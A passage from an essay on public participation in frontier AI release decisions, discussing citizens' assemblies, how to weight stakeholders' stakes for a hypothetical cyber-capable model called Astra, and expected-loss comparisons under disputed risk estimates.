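Judging by OpenAI's account, the release of Astra was at level 0. Ovadya and colleagues mention level 2 as a possibility for decisions about releasing a model. At that level, an assembly of randomly selected citizens could have set the conditions for access to the cyber capabilities, and OpenAI could have vetoed those conditions only under the agreed rules. At level 4, the assembly could have met automatically after a Critical rating, though OpenAI could still have influenced whether it met because OpenAI does the rating.

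A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process. The levels also don't specify who takes part. Someone has to define the population from which the organisers draw the assembly, perhaps without good estimates of anyone's stakes.

The simplest fallback is to treat all stakes as equal. This requires no data, takes no time and leaves little to manipulate. It suits decisions that might kill everyone, where several measures give equal stakes anyway, but it is much less suitable for decisions about access to cyber tools. If one person in 10,000 does Quentin's kind of work, an assembly of 100 people drawn at random has only about a 1% chance of including anyone who does.

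Reserved seats would guarantee these people a place, but the number of seats also determines how much weight they get. Ten seats out of 100 would give each person in Quentin's line of work about 1,100 times the influence of someone outside it. If the organisers can't show that these people's stakes are that much larger, they could let them speak but not vote, since the assembly mainly lacks their knowledge. A lottery among people who do the work would probably be a fairer way to fill the seats than nominations by industry associations, which might choose people from large firms.

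Organisers could instead group people into broad classes. For Astra, these might be people who rely on vulnerable services, people who protect those services, and people whose work the safety checks merely interrupt. Occupation and place of residence are easier to verify than individual claims, so people have less room to exaggerate. But everyone in a class counts the same, which is the problem that made exposure scores misleading about Lena and Milan. Classes are good enough for deciding whom to invite, but weighting votes by class would still require a ratio between the classes.

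### Asking everyone

The remaining fallback is to ask as many people as possible and give no answer an official weight. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a global consultation with three tiers. First, AI companies would use their models to ask people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. The answers would produce a draft within months, which could show where regions disagree. Second, people would discuss the issues online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct the draft. Third, where time allowed, there would be local and national citizens' assemblies, along with referendums where possible. A global assembly could then approve, change or replace the earlier text. No court could enforce the result, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights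 did.

The first tier is technically plausible. Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. A survey that fast would have fitted into the weeks before Astra's release. But Anthropic's survey covered only its own customers and asked mainly how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Those questions are easier to answer than who should have access to hacking tools.

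Landemore acknowledges that the people who answer may not represent humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. She also cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and tended to cover a narrower range than the world's moral views, so their summary of the answers could be biased too. She replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion. Her reply is less reassuring for frontier AI, because some decisions about it may be irreversible. Someone who has never used a chatbot may also depend on the water supply that Quentin protects.

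Organisers could still use stakes to publish the answers by class as well as by region, for example by separating people in exposed occupations from everyone else. In the Cambridge housing example, such a report would have shown that the 10% who voted yes were the renters who might lose their homes, without officially giving anyone's vote more weight.

People's answers seem to depend on who gains and who loses. Social Europe describes a survey in 11 countries from the spring of 2024 in which support for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Such an authority, rather than the companies, could define the classes.

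Large consultations and assemblies are slow, but they can begin before a company finishes a model. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency. It could also review afterwards whether they acted legitimately, which is a natural use for ex post measures. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, report that a global assembly was already being set up, with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance.

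*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, bases its case for an assembly on the need for trust between rivals. Companies and governments might agree to slow down if each could be confident that the others would too. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators can provide this confidence if AI companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. The same doubt applies to measuring stakes. If OpenAI alone decided how much Petra and Quentin had to lose, they and OpenAI's rivals would have little reason to accept the figures.

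### Rough estimates and disputed probabilities

Many of these uses don't require exact figures. Deciding whom to invite takes only a threshold, and large errors in the weights can leave the result of a lopsided vote unchanged. Quentin obviously has more at stake in access to defensive tools than someone who uses Astra to plan holidays. HUDERIA also lets teams rely on qualitative judgement where they lack numbers.

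Sometimes the probability doesn't affect how people's stakes compare. If a decision only adds a risk that everyone dies, Jonas's stake in years of life is 7.5 times Karin's, however large the risk is, so people who disagree completely about the danger can still agree on the comparison.

The probability matters much more when the choice is between a certain loss for a few people and a small risk to many. Suppose that if Astra is limited, each of 20,000 defenders loses the equivalent of 0.01 years of healthy life, or 200 years in total. A full release would give each of 100 million people an extra chance *q* of losing one year. Their total expected loss is 100 million × *q*, which is also 200 years if *q* is two in a million.

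If credible estimates of *q* range from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, the public's expected loss is anywhere from 10 to 10,000 years. The limits take away 20 times as many years as they save at the low end, but save 50 times as many as they take away at the high end. If better tools help defenders more than attackers, *q* is negative, and the public gains from a full release as well. A rough estimate can't settle whether the limits do more good than harm, because the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand and may even differ on whether the public gains or loses from a full release.

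The launch of superintelligence raises the same difficulty. If success adds 20 years of life, Jonas gains from a launch only if the risk of failure is below 25%. Officials could average experts' risk estimates, but the result would depend on which experts they chose. They could also publish the threshold, which helps if all credible estimates fall on one side of it. If the estimates fall on both sides, people at least know what they disagree about, but nobody can defend a precise set of weights.

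This kind of dispute matters less for deciding whom to admit than for deciding how much weight each person gets. People who disagree about *q* can still agree that Petra could be badly hurt if attackers shut down her hospital. Organisers could admit everyone whose expected loss passes a threshold on at least one credible estimate. This would let in some people who turn out to have nothing at stake, and in a referendum they might outvote the people who do. It would do less harm in a consultation that reports its answers by class. Someone would still have to decide which estimates are credible, and a company that wants to release a model is poorly placed to do so.
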